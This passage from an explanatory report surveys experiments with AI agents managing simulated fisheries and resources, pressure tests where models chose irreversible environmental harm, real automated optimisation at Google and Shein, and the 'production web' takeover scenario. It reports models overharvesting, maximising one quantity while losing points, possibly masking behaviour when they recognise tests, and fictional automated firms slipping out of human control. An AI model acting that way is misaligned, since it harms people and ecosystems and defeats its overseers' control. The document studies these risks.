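| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 26% |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 17% to 20% |

Most of the models in the last row took everything in the first month, for a combined 100 tons. Restraint would have given them 600 tons over the year. Companies have since replaced all these models with more capable ones, so the scores are out of date, but the reasons for the failures are still useful.

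One reason, Piatti and colleagues found, was that most models failed to work out how their own catch would later affect the group. The models also did better with fish than with sheep or widgets, possibly because the fishing version has only one quantity to track.

Agents that could talk overused the resource 21% less than agents that couldn't, and 62% of what they said was negotiation. Automated firms may not be able to negotiate in this way, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce. Programs that only read prices and place orders would not talk to each other at all.

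Even a group that talks can be vulnerable to one greedy member. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others argued with it.

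### What if everyone did the same?

Piatti and colleagues also tried *universalisation*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted as you do. When agents' instructions included this question, the resource lasted significantly longer.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeats the fishery experiment and gives the wording of the added sentence. The sentence warns each agent that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount, so the agent gets the answer to the hardest calculation along with the moral reminder. Large models such as GPT-4-turbo could sustain the fishery with or without the sentence, while smaller models failed without it, as one would expect if the sentence mainly supplies missing arithmetic. The study had only three runs for each set-up, so it can confirm the broad pattern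 but not the exact rates.

Curvo and colleagues then put DeepSeek-V3, which managed the fishery well, in the same lake as GPT-4o-mini, which managed it badly, in ratios of four to one and two to three. The stronger model could lead the weaker one to fish more carefully. Together with the result from the greedy newcomer, this suggests that a model's behavior when tested alone is a poor predictor of its behavior among other models.

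A description of the agents' relationships can also affect how well they manage the fish. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3. They kept the fishing rules the same and added a passage about how much the agents liked or trusted one another, or followed one another's proposals. They compared groups of three agents with wholly friendly relations to groups with wholly hostile ones, across 12 combinations of model and relationship. The friendly groups managed the lake clearly better in 10 of the 12.

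Describing the models' relationships as friendly did not reliably produce better results than leaving relationships out of the prompt. GPT-4.1 in groups of five did about equally well either way, Llama-3.3 often did much better with friendly relationships, and the other two models sometimes did better and sometimes worse. Even stating that all relationships were neutral changed the results. Shen and colleagues also had groups of models debate factual questions, and friendly relationships usually made their final answers less accurate. Managing a fishery requires both restraint and a correct estimate of the stock, so a prompt that encourages agreement could help with one and harm the other.

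### Agents that write their own laws

In GovSim, an agent can promise to take 10 tons and then take 30. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make rules that the software enforces. After each harvest they can propose laws, written as short computer programs, that cap catches, impose fines, move savings from one agent to another or expel a member. Before the vote, the software tries each law on a copy of the fishery and shows the voters its effects. If a majority approves, the law applies in every later round.

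Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round, so five agents need 35. An agent drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover its need. Rehm varied how many fish the lake could hold and counted a run as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved. The table covers eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and each percentage is based on 40 runs.

| Lake | Final sustainable catch | Success without laws | Success with laws |
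|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although the improvement is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. They hardly helped when fish were scarce. A catch of 35 from a full lake of 56 fish leaves 21, which double to 42. The next catch of 35 leaves 7, which double to 14, and the agents then catch all 14. Four agents would need only 28 fish, so the lake would refill every time.

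The agents often drafted laws to expel a member and then voted against them. Laws whose preview named the victim made up 17% of all proposals, and voters passed 1.6% of them, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

To find out why, Rehm took one law from a run and held votes on different versions of it. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, but 55% were when the same removal would happen only in a later crisis, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap, even though most of them correctly described the removal in their own words. In a separate test, adding one sentence could raise the share of agents approving their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Whoever writes the preview and the instructions can therefore decide the outcome of the vote.

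The community could also survive without expelling anyone. In another version, it began with a shared reserve of 100 units. At the lake's smallest size, the agents were 7 units short each round, so the reserve could cover the shortfall for 14 rounds, and the game lasted 12. The success rate rose to 27.5%, usually with all five agents still present. However, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, although the reserve was large enough in all of them. Giving the models more time to reason produced the same success rate, but every success came from reducing the number of agents.

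The software favored the agents over the fish by rejecting any catch limit low enough to force a member into poverty. The community therefore could not choose to close the fishery and go hungry for a few rounds. Real governments often face the same pressure when they cut quotas. A legislature of AI agents could pass only the laws its designers allowed.

### Sound play, then runaway growth

A single model with no rivals can also fail. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026; first released in 2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played four very simple games, with 10 runs of 100 steps per game. At every step it received the current numbers, a separate reward for each goal and the full history of the run.

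| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity in range | Keep a level near its target despite random changes | Mostly successful |
| Two quantities in range | Do the same for two independent levels | Often drove one level far above its target |
| Sustainable harvest | Take food from a stock that regrows | One model took too little, the other too much |
| Two growing goals | Divide 10 units a step between goals with diminishing returns | Often gave everything to one goal |

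Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted to classify the failures rather than rank the models, so they published examples and full logs but no overall failure rates. Some runs went well to the end, but in many others the model played sensibly for tens of steps and then stopped doing so.

In one run, GPT-4o mini kept two levels close to their targets for 41 steps. It then began adding to the second level at almost every step, even when that level was already too high. By step 100 the level was 227 above its target. Under the game's formula, the model was earning about 3 points a step for what it added and losing about 2,270 for the excess, and it received both figures each time. In another run it added 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions. It finished nearly 11,000 above a target of 100.

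The game with two growing goals produced similar results. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first goal from step 11 until the end. By then, another 10 units for that goal earned about 1 point, while giving them to the neglected goal would have earned about 6 and reduced a large penalty for imbalance. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a plainer account of the work, that a hint in the instructions about the need for balance notably improved results. Some runs still failed with the hint.

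These results show a failure that the theorem about incomplete objectives does not cover. The theorem explains how an optimiser destroys what its objective leaves out, but the objective here was complete. The rewards included a penalty for excess, and the model kept increasing the quantity even as it lost points. Giving a language model a complete list of goals therefore does not guarantee that it will pursue them all.

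The cause is uncertain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may fall back on maximising one number when a task becomes confusing, or may continue the pattern of their own earlier answers, since language models learn by predicting what comes next in a text. The steps of five in the accelerating run look more like a continued pattern than a plan. Running the games without the history, which the tasks don't really require, would help to distinguish the two explanations. The damage to a real resource would be the same either way, but if the history is the cause, an operator could fix the problem by giving the model only the latest figures.

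The models did less badly in the harvesting game. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum and then took 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, although it could have taken 5 at every step indefinitely. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth, but it never exhausted the stock. Extinction is impossible in this game because at least one unit always grows back.

### Choices that cannot be undone

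The open model that Northen and Wang put under pressure chose irreversible harm about a quarter of the time on average, but the rate changed suddenly between levels of pressure. The table shows how many of the 22 irreversible scenarios ended in the harmful choice at each level, for the original model and two versions with further training.

| Pressure on the model | Original | Light extra training | Heavy extra training |
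|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A business target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One metric as the sole objective | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat of decommissioning | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Maximum pressure | 17 | 1 | 7 |
| Overall score | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.086 |

At the highest level, the original model took the irreversible option in 77% of scenarios and the lightly trained one in 4.5%. The overall score is a weighted average of the six rates, with the first and last given half weight. It ranges from 0, for a model that never chose irreversible harm, to 1, for a model that always did. The original model scored 0.250, equivalent to 5.5 of the 22 scenarios.

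The score rose most when the instructions told the model to ignore side effects. A model that then ignores them is obeying its operator, so the score partly measures obedience. The damage to a forest is the same whether the model acts out of obedience or indifference, but the remedy may differ. A law could forbid operators to give such an instruction, whereas indifference would have to be corrected in the model.

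Letting the original model write a short answer before choosing did not help. It took the harmful option in 4 of the 22 scenarios even under neutral wording, and in 20 under maximum pressure. This result is less reliable because around half of the written answers ended without a clear choice, and the researchers then had to force one.

### Training a model to value living things

In an earlier paper, *Bioalignment* (2026), Northen and Wang measured whether models prefer synthetic or biological solutions to problems in materials, energy, manufacturing and algorithms, and found that models can be biased towards synthetic ones. Further training on as little as half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) shifted two small models towards biology without reducing their general ability. But a model can rate spider silk highly as a material and still approve a plan that destroys the spiders'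 habitat. Northen and Wang now doubt that teaching models that biology is useful will make them better stewards.

For the pressure tests, the researchers trained the model on different material, which included accounts adapted from 198 World Bank project evaluations and presented outcomes in which people, the living world and AI systems all benefit. The core collection was only about 450,000 tokens. The model learned by predicting the text, as in its original training, instead of earning rewards for answers that people liked. The researchers hoped that this would affect its decisions more deeply than a habit of talking about sustainability would.

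The trained versions did as well as the original on a short test of general knowledge. They also went ahead in all 16 cases where going ahead was correct, such as controlling crop pests, so they had not simply learned to refuse. Instructing the models to talk warmly about sustainability but put the business figure first raised the original model's score to 0.973 and the lightly trained version's to only 0.068.

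More training made the model less resistant to pressure, which surprised the researchers. At maximum pressure, the heavily trained version took the irreversible option in 7 scenarios, and the lightly trained version took it in 1. Northen and Wang speculate that heavy training made the model fragile, but they don't know why.

The training also can't stop an operator who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from altering the model. Northen and Wang did not test whether someone could deliberately train the disposition out, and they say earlier research suggests that attempts to prevent this will probably fail. A regulator could therefore approve a model for managing a fishery and later find that the operator is running an altered version.

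### How far to trust the pressure scores

Northen and Wang gave the same scenarios to 21 deployed models, whose scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.927. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored zero, and the next five models scored between 0.114 and 0.232. Most of the others expressed high concern for living things but chose irreversible harm under pressure.

The ranking is tentative because each model took the test only once. AI systems wrote the scenarios under human supervision, and Claude models helped throughout the project, so the test could favour Claude models. Northen and Wang acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They keep the scenarios private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't judge whether each "irreversible" option is the worse decision or whether the wording gives away the expected answer.

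Small technical changes also affect the results. When Northen and Wang updated one software library and changed nothing else, the original model's score fell from 0.250 to 0.196. This drop of 0.054 is not much smaller than the gap of 0.082 between the lightly and heavily trained versions. The finding that heavier training makes a model less robust could therefore depend on the set-up, although it also appeared when the models wrote out their answers. The difference between the original model and the lightly trained one is much larger than this drop.

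How a question is asked can affect the result more than which model answers it. Another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.487 when it could reason before answering. On a related test that required quick choices with reasoning switched off, it made the harmful choice in only 4% of cases. The two tests differ in several ways, and neither has been shown to predict what a model does once a company deploys it. Three other open models gave a usable answer to fewer than half the questions, so Northen and Wang published no score for them.

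Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as earlier research has found. A score of zero could mean that a model would refuse to drain a real wetland, or that it recognised draining the wetland as the wrong answer to a test question. A high score is harder to attribute to test recognition, and it shows that ordinary business language can lead a model to make the harmful choice, at least in a test.

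### When saving the fish does not pay

None of these experiments involved a real resource, and the simulated ones are unusually easy to manage. The agents in GovSim know exactly how many fish are in the lake and learn every catch after each harvest. Soviet whaling inspectors and the International Whaling Commission had neither kind of information. The lake also contains no other species, so an agent can take half the fish every month indefinitely and be rated a perfect manager.

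The fish also double every month, which makes conservation profitable. If they grew by only 1% a month, the five agents could take about 1 ton a month without reducing the stock, or 12 tons in a year, while emptying the lake at once would give them 100. An agent with perfect foresight that wanted only the largest catch within the year would destroy the fishery, for much the same reason as the owner in Clark's model kills the last whale. GovSim therefore measures foresight more than concern for the fish. As models get better at planning, their scores should rise, but they should also get better at recognising when killing off a slow-growing species is more profitable than conserving it.

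A test of whether a model cares about nature would have to include cases where protecting it means giving something up. Most of Northen and Wang's scenarios offer a short-term gain from doing harm, but they always include an option that benefits people, nature and the AI system. The researchers also wrote 64 scenarios in which helping one of the three can hurt another. In these, even the lightly trained model made harmful choices about 31% of the time at the first five levels of pressure and 37.5% of the time at the highest. Northen and Wang have not yet worked out how often the model sacrificed nature for people or people for nature, which a government would need to know before letting such a model set a catch limit.

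## Data-centre cooling and ultra-fast fashion: automated optimisation in firms today

Firms already let software make decisions that affect their use of energy and materials, without a person approving each one. Google gave an AI system control of the cooling in several data centres to save energy. The online retailer Shein lets software choose which clothes to reorder, so it can offer many designs without accumulating unsold stock. Both companies report that the software works well. Yet in 2025 Google used more electricity than in any previous year, and Shein's emissions were a fifth higher than in 2023.

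### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Servers give off heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. The best setting for each of these machines depends on the others and on the weather, so fixed rules work poorly. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to find better settings.

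The examples were past readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, power use and pump speeds. One group of networks learned to predict *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could reject any setting likely to push the data centre outside its operating limits.

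At this stage the system only gave advice. Cooling used 40% less energy when engineers at a live data centre switched the recommendations on, and PUE rose again as soon as they switched them off.

Data-centre operators found that carrying out the AI system's advice took too much effort, and asked whether the system could do it for them. Gamble and Gao describe the resulting system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, the AI takes sensor readings and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It picks the combination it predicts will use the least energy within safety limits written by the operators. A local control system then checks the chosen actions against its own limits and carries them out. The equipment controlled this way includes fans and ventilation, according to MIT Technology Review's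 *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

The system discards any action it is unsure about. If it breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return to the ordinary rules at any time. Google also confined it to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some possible savings. When the system first took control, cooling was about 12% more efficient than before, and nine months later it was about 30% more efficient. One operator was surprised to see the system use winter weather to produce colder water. These are the company's own figures from the first months of use, but the design is a good example of delegating control to a system that operators can switch off.

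### A small saving on a growing bill

Cooling accounts for a small part of a modern data centre's energy use. Suppose a data centre needs 12 units of energy for cooling and other overheads for every 100 its computers use, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.12. Evans and Gao report that the 40% saving on cooling reduced the overhead by 15%. The same reduction here would lower the overhead from 12 units to 10.2 and the data centre's total from 112 to 110.2, a saving of 1.6%.

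PUE can also improve while total energy use rises. If Google doubled the computers' consumption from 100 units to 200 and the overhead rose from 12 to only 20, PUE would fall from 1.12 to 1.10, but the building would use 220 units instead of 112. The controller doesn't influence how many computers Google installs, and its objective doesn't include the energy they use.

| Year | Electricity used by Google's data centres (million MWh) |
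|---|---|
| 2014 | about 4 |
| 2020 | 14.4 |
| 2024 | 30.8 |
| 2025 | over 42 |

The first three figures are from TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*. The last is based on New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*, which attributes more than 97% of the company's 43.6 million MWh to data centres. Google's total electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). At that pace, growth in demand cancels a 1.6% saving in less than three weeks.

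Using more electricity need not raise emissions if the power is clean. Google's electricity-related emissions fell by 3% in 2025, Axios reports, although its total emissions rose by 18%, mainly because of manufacturing chips and servers. But the electricity figure depends on the accounting. In Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, emissions from purchased energy are 2.8 million tonnes if Google gets credit for its clean-energy contracts, and 15.1 million tonnes if they are calculated from the average mix on the grids that supply Google. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports Google's estimate that its footprint would have been five times larger without those contracts and its more efficient hardware and software.

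Google's data centres also need water, and the company's water consumption rose by 34% in 2025 to about 41 billion litres. Evaporating water can save electricity on cooling, so a controller designed to minimise only energy use might use more water. Neither DeepMind account gives a figure for water. Growth in the number of servers could explain the whole increase, and nothing suggests that the controller added to it.

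### How Shein decides what to make

Shein began testing its ordering system in 2014, according to KrASIA's *Shein launches Hong Kong public offering with its efficiency model in focus*. The company calls it Large-scale Automated Test and Reorder. Shein explains the method in the document it published in 2026 before listing its shares in Hong Kong.

Shein first has a factory make only 100 to 200 items of a new design, then puts them on sale while software tracks how customers respond in real time. If the design sells well, the software calculates how many more to make and when, and sends the order to one of the company's suppliers, chosen for expertise, price and spare capacity. KrASIA's *Shein's IPO case rests on the technology behind its fashion business* describes how these reorders go out without anyone approving them. Designs that sell badly are not reordered. Shein used more than 7,500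 contract manufacturers in 2025, and can restock a popular item in as few as five days.

Shein says that this keeps its unsold stock to a low single-digit percentage, and that it turned over its inventory every 36 days in 2025. The claim about unsold stock is plausible, because a retailer that orders 10,000 copies of a dress nobody wants may have to dump most of them, while Shein would be left with 200 at most.

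But the percentage may not include everything that goes unsold on Shein's website. Other merchants sell there too, and Inside Retail's *A US$99m loss, a €3 toll and a valuation halved* (2026) points out that this moves the risk of unsold stock onto them. The Swiss campaign group Public Eye objects more broadly in *Shein's IPO* (2026) that Shein defines overproduction as making goods it fails to sell, so a dress that someone buys, wears once and throws away counts as a success. About 4,700 new styles a day appeared on the site in early 2026. If each started with its own test batch, the tests alone would require between 470,000 and 940,000 garments a day.

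### What drove Shein's emissions

The emissions, orders and sales in this table are from the listing document, and the other two rows follow from them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total emissions (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | 21.3 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| Orders (million) | 715 | 919 | 1,078 |
| Emissions per order (kg) | 29.8 | 28.5 | 23.8 |
| Sales of goods by Shein itself (billion dollars) | 31.2 | 35.4 | 37.1 |
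| Emissions per dollar of those sales (kg) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Shein's orders rose by 51% in two years while emissions per order fell by 20%, so total emissions rose by 20%. On these figures, sales growth accounts for the whole increase. The fall in emissions per order may overstate the improvement, though, because the orders include purchases from other merchants. Emissions relative to the goods that Shein sells itself hardly changed. If the count excludes emissions from making other merchants' goods, Shein's emissions per order would fall as those merchants sold more, even if no factory became cleaner.

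Shein's transport emissions were 8.52 million tonnes in 2024, about a third of its total. The Financial Express' *Fashion retailer Shein's transport emissions rise 13.7pc* (2025) reports that Shein relies mainly on air freight. The transport figure also includes lorries and ships, so aircraft alone accounted for somewhat less than a third. According to Shein's *Planet*, making and transporting products together caused about 96% of the 2025 emissions covered by the company's 2030 targets.

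Changes in accounting can look like changes in pollution. Shein first reported transport emissions of 6.35 million tonnes for 2023, then raised the figure to 7.49 million after revising its method, according to The Exchange Asia's *Shein Transport Emissions Surge 13.7% in 2024*. Comparing the original figure with the one for 2024 gives a rise of 34%, but the rise was 13.7% when both years were measured the same way.

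The ordering software is partly responsible for the growth in sales, because it lets Shein try thousands of designs at little risk. It also suits air freight, since a fashion may be over by the time a container ship arrives. But Shein, not the software, decided where to keep the clothes. Goods stored in central warehouses in mainland China brought in over 90% of Shein's revenue in 2025. The company could use the same software to restock warehouses closer to its customers, and says it wants to produce and ship from nearer to them.

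Low prices have a separate effect on Shein's emissions per dollar of sales. Eco-Business' *Shein earns SBTi validation for decarbonisation targets* cites dresses at $5 and jeans at $10. For the same value of sales, Shein emits twice as much CO2 as Inditex, Zara's owner, according to mind Retail's *Why Shein emits twice as much CO2 as Inditex for equivalent revenue* (2026). Part of that gap is probably because a dollar buys more clothing at Shein. A retailer that ordered everything by hand but charged the same prices would have the same problem.

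Shein aims to cut most of its indirect emissions by 25% between 2023 and 2030. By 2025 the emissions covered by this target were 5% above their 2023 level, and those outside it had more than doubled, from 3.1 to 6.5 million tonnes. The company's managers could change the software's instructions at any time, but they would lose sales. Governments have had more effect so far. The United States ended a customs exemption for small parcels in 2025, Shein raised its prices there, and its American revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 14% lower than a year earlier.

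### How much of a saving comes back

Efficiency can encourage growth, which is the rebound effect. Suppose a clothing company makes 1,000 garments a week and sells 720. New software cuts the unsold share from 28% to 4%, so the company needs to make only 750 garments to sell 720, which saves 250. It also spends a quarter less on production for each garment it sells, and uses the money to cut its prices. If sales rise by 20%, to 864, it has to make 900 garments. It saves only 100 of the expected 250, so the rebound is 60%. If sales rise by 40%, to 1,008, it has to make 1,050, more than before it had the software. Economists call this *backfire*, or the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

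Most measured rebounds are smaller than that. Steve Sorrell concluded in a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre that for heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries, people usually offset less than 30% of the saving by using more of the same service. Estimates for whole economies are higher, because people also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make. Paul Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues reviewed these estimates in 2021 and concluded that the rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings. Their evidence is less certain because it depends largely on economic models, and neither review was about AI or fashion.

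Lower waste alone seems unlikely to cause backfire at Shein. According to Public Eye, the cost of the goods it sold was about 32% of its revenue. If production is a third of the price, reducing that cost by a quarter lowers the price by only about 8%, and this price cut would have to raise sales by a third to cancel the saving. Low wages, cheap materials, advertising and a constant supply of new designs are likely to matter more to sales. The ordering software helps Shein supply new designs, so its largest effect on the environment may have little to do with waste.

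Google's cooling controller can't have caused much of a rebound either. A 1.6% saving on electricity is far too small to explain growth of 37% in a year, and without the controller Google would probably have used slightly more. But in 2016, Evans and Gao reported that Google got about 3.5 times as much computing from the same energy as it had five years earlier. Such improvements make computing cheaper and new uses affordable, including AI, so some of the growth since then may be a rebound. Nobody knows how much, because demand for AI would have grown anyway. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms* describes the long-term effect of AI on emissions as contested. In some analyses, AI brings a net benefit if investment and climate policy support it, while in others rebound effects outweigh the gains.

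### When farms follow the same advice

Optimisation can also harm a living system even when it achieves exactly what its users want. Sensors on farms collect data on soil, weather and crops, and machine-learning systems use the data to recommend ways to raise yields. Victor Galaz and colleagues studied the risks in a 2021 paper, which a co-author summarises in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*. They counted $8.5 billion of investment in AI for farming, fish farming and forestry between 2007 and 2020, most of it in farming. They accept that the benefits can be substantial.

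The Stockholm Resilience Centre explains that an AI system trained on large industrial farms may give smallholders flawed recommendations. Sensors are scarce in poor regions, and the systems struggle to learn from what generations of local farmers know. Hayek thought a planner would lack this kind of unwritten knowledge. A system trained on past conditions may also fail as ecosystems change.

Galaz and colleagues also warn that environmental analysis could become concentrated in a few companies, and that a small fault could then spread through a whole connected system. Suppose 1,000 farms each make their own decisions, and each has a 5% chance of a disastrous mistake in any year. About 50 farms lose their harvest every year, and the others can feed the region. If all 1,000 follow one system with the same 5% chance of error, the average loss is still 50 harvests a year, but in one year out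 of twenty every farm fails at once. A planner that maximised average yield would rate the two arrangements equally, and would choose the shared system if it raised yields even slightly. Connecting farm equipment to shared networks also exposes it to cyberattacks, a risk that the FBI and the US Department of Agriculture have both warned about.

Farming has suffered from uniformity even without AI. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the maize crop in the United States. Most of the country's maize shared an inherited trait that seed companies had chosen because it saved labour and made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. This had worked until the disease arrived, but the same trait made the plants vulnerable to the fungus.

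## The scenario of a fully automated production network

Google's cooling controller and Shein's ordering software work for companies with human managers and customers. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, describes a fictional economy whose companies need no human managers or customers. It uses this story of a "production web" to illustrate what it calls diffusion of responsibility, in which AI does great harm although no single company or government is mainly accountable. The story has become a standard example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, uses it as one of its two forecasting scenarios.

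### How the loop closes

The scenario begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff, and it soon replaces many managers, including some chief executives. Other software and robots then take over almost every remaining job. Products become cheaper and living standards rise in almost every country, so few people have a reason to object.

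A company that keeps human workers can't match the prices of one that doesn't, so nearly all firms eventually automate or close. Automated firms also prefer to trade with each other, because a deal between two programs is faster than one that waits for a person. In the end, automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight, together with factories that can build almost anything, supply each other with everything they need. They still sell cheap goods to the rest of the world, but no longer depend on it.

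An economy can grow without consumers if its owners reinvest everything. Household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), and most households can spend because somebody pays them to work. But investment can replace this spending. Suppose that factories worth 100 produce 30 a year after repairs. If people consume 27 and firms invest 3, the economy grows by 3%. If people consume nothing and firms invest all 30, it grows by 30%.

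It is harder to explain why owners would want this, since factories that only build more factories are no use to them. In the story, the companies' programs learned their goals by imitating human business leaders, and ended up with a mix of profit, size, market share and status. A program that pursues size for its own sake would keep building. Soviet whalers also produced tonnage nobody could use, but the state paid them to. Private shareholders would have to tolerate such waste or lose the power to prevent it, and the story doesn't explain how they lose that power.

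### Why nobody stops it

Officials in the story try to find out how the companies make so much so cheaply, but they find no records that a person could follow. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, the firms' sites are well protected and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen are running out, although nobody chose to use them up. Shutting the companies down leads at best to decades of hardship and possibly famine, and at worst to war or extinction.

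Real governments have more power than the scenario suggests. They can refuse building permits, seize land and cut off electricity. An inspector who doesn't understand a company's reasoning can still see from a satellite image that it has drained a marsh. Critch and Russell reply that people might fail to agree on when to act, and that oil companies have obstructed regulation in many countries.

Kulveit and colleagues add that governments may lose their reason to act. States have long depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, so they have had to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content. A state that taxes automated companies and runs automated police would depend on its citizens much less. *Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, already tend to be less responsive to their people. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a well-established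 democracy before it found oil, so institutions that are already strong may survive such a change.

The closest real event that Critch and Russell describe is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies together wiped more than $1 trillion off US share prices within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage, which is much harder to do with an emptied aquifer or an extinct species.

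Of the three resources in the story, oxygen is the least likely to run out. Burning all the world's known coal, oil and gas would use only about 2% of the oxygen in the air, and the resulting carbon dioxide would cause a catastrophe long before the loss of oxygen made breathing difficult. Farmland and fresh water are much scarcer, and people already use a large share of both.

### Outbidding people for land

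Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose access to land, energy and raw materials without any AI seizing power. AI systems might outcompete people for these resources, making necessities unaffordable even though the economy is richer than ever.

Suppose a hectare of land yields 8 tonnes of wheat a year, which sells for $200 a tonne. Growing it costs $1,200, so the farmer can pay up to $400 a year in rent. An automated company then offers $2,000 a year for the same hectare, to build a solar farm that will power its factories. The farmer can match that offer only if wheat rises to $400 a tonne. People with a good income can afford the more expensive bread, but those who have lost their wages may not be able to. This can happen without the company intending harm or owning the land, because a human landlord only has to accept the highest offer.

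A marsh next to a wheat field earns no rent, so nobody bids to keep it. Unless a law or a charitable owner protects it, the marsh will probably be lost before the field is. Competition for land could therefore harm ecosystems well before people go hungry.

Rising prices would restrain automated firms, as they restrain the users of tin in Hayek's example. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists expensive electricity among the forces that could slow the expansion of AI. This is a good reason to doubt that automated firms would carelessly exhaust anything they have to buy. But an expensive resource goes to whoever pays the most, which doesn't help people who have no money. High prices also can't protect an aquifer that anyone with a pump may drain for free.

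Governments could give people more money. Kulveit and colleagues consider a milder outcome in which people live well on dividends, redistribution or a basic income while their share of the economy shrinks. People could then afford bread, but the money would protect the marsh only if they chose to spend some of it on buying the land, and they would be bidding against competitors who grow richer every year.

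### Is growth the underlying problem?

O'Neill and colleagues blame the economic system in which companies develop AI. AI researchers use the term *alignment problem* for the difficulty of making AI systems behave as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues argue that there is also an *economic* alignment problem, because an economy devoted to endless growth conflicts with human wellbeing and the environment. They fear that AI developed in such an economy would learn to pursue growth as a goal, and that a very capable system might treat people as little more than resources for its own expansion.

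The scenario builds on an earlier thought experiment. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) imagined that an AI more intelligent than humans appeared in an economy that governments leave largely to markets. He argued that such policies make disastrous results more likely. Business leaders would not be safe either, because the machines would also do business leaders' jobs better than they do.

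The claim that AI would learn to pursue growth is the weakest part of this diagnosis. Companies train their models to predict text, solve problems and follow instructions, not to raise national output. The operator then supplies a goal, which is often the operator's own profit. If growth does damage through AI, it will probably be because growing firms buy and use the systems that help them grow.

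The diagnoses also differ on when the danger begins. Critch and Russell think it becomes acute once automated firms no longer need people. O'Neill and colleagues think firms with human managers already cause it and that AI would make it worse. The Soviet whaling industry partly supports this second view, because its targets kept rising and it destroyed whale populations without AI. But ending growth would not be enough, since a steady catch can also exceed what a stock can replace each year.

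### Waste heat

Some researchers expect AI to raise economic growth about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year, which they call *explosive growth*. Others predict that AI will add only a few percent to world output over a decade. At the faster rate, the economy would approach physical limits much sooner. The simplest of these limits to calculate is heat.

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. They now use about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. Waste heat equal to 1% of that sunlight would be 1,220 terawatts, or about 2.4 watts for every square metre of the planet's surface. Energy use would have to grow 61-fold to produce that much heat, which would take about 139 years at 3% growth a year and about 16 years at 30%.

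Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. They calculate the warming from the physical law that a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. To radiate 1% more heat, the planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, has to rise by about 0.25%. The average surface temperature is about 288 degrees above absolute zero, so the planet would warm by about 0.7 °C.

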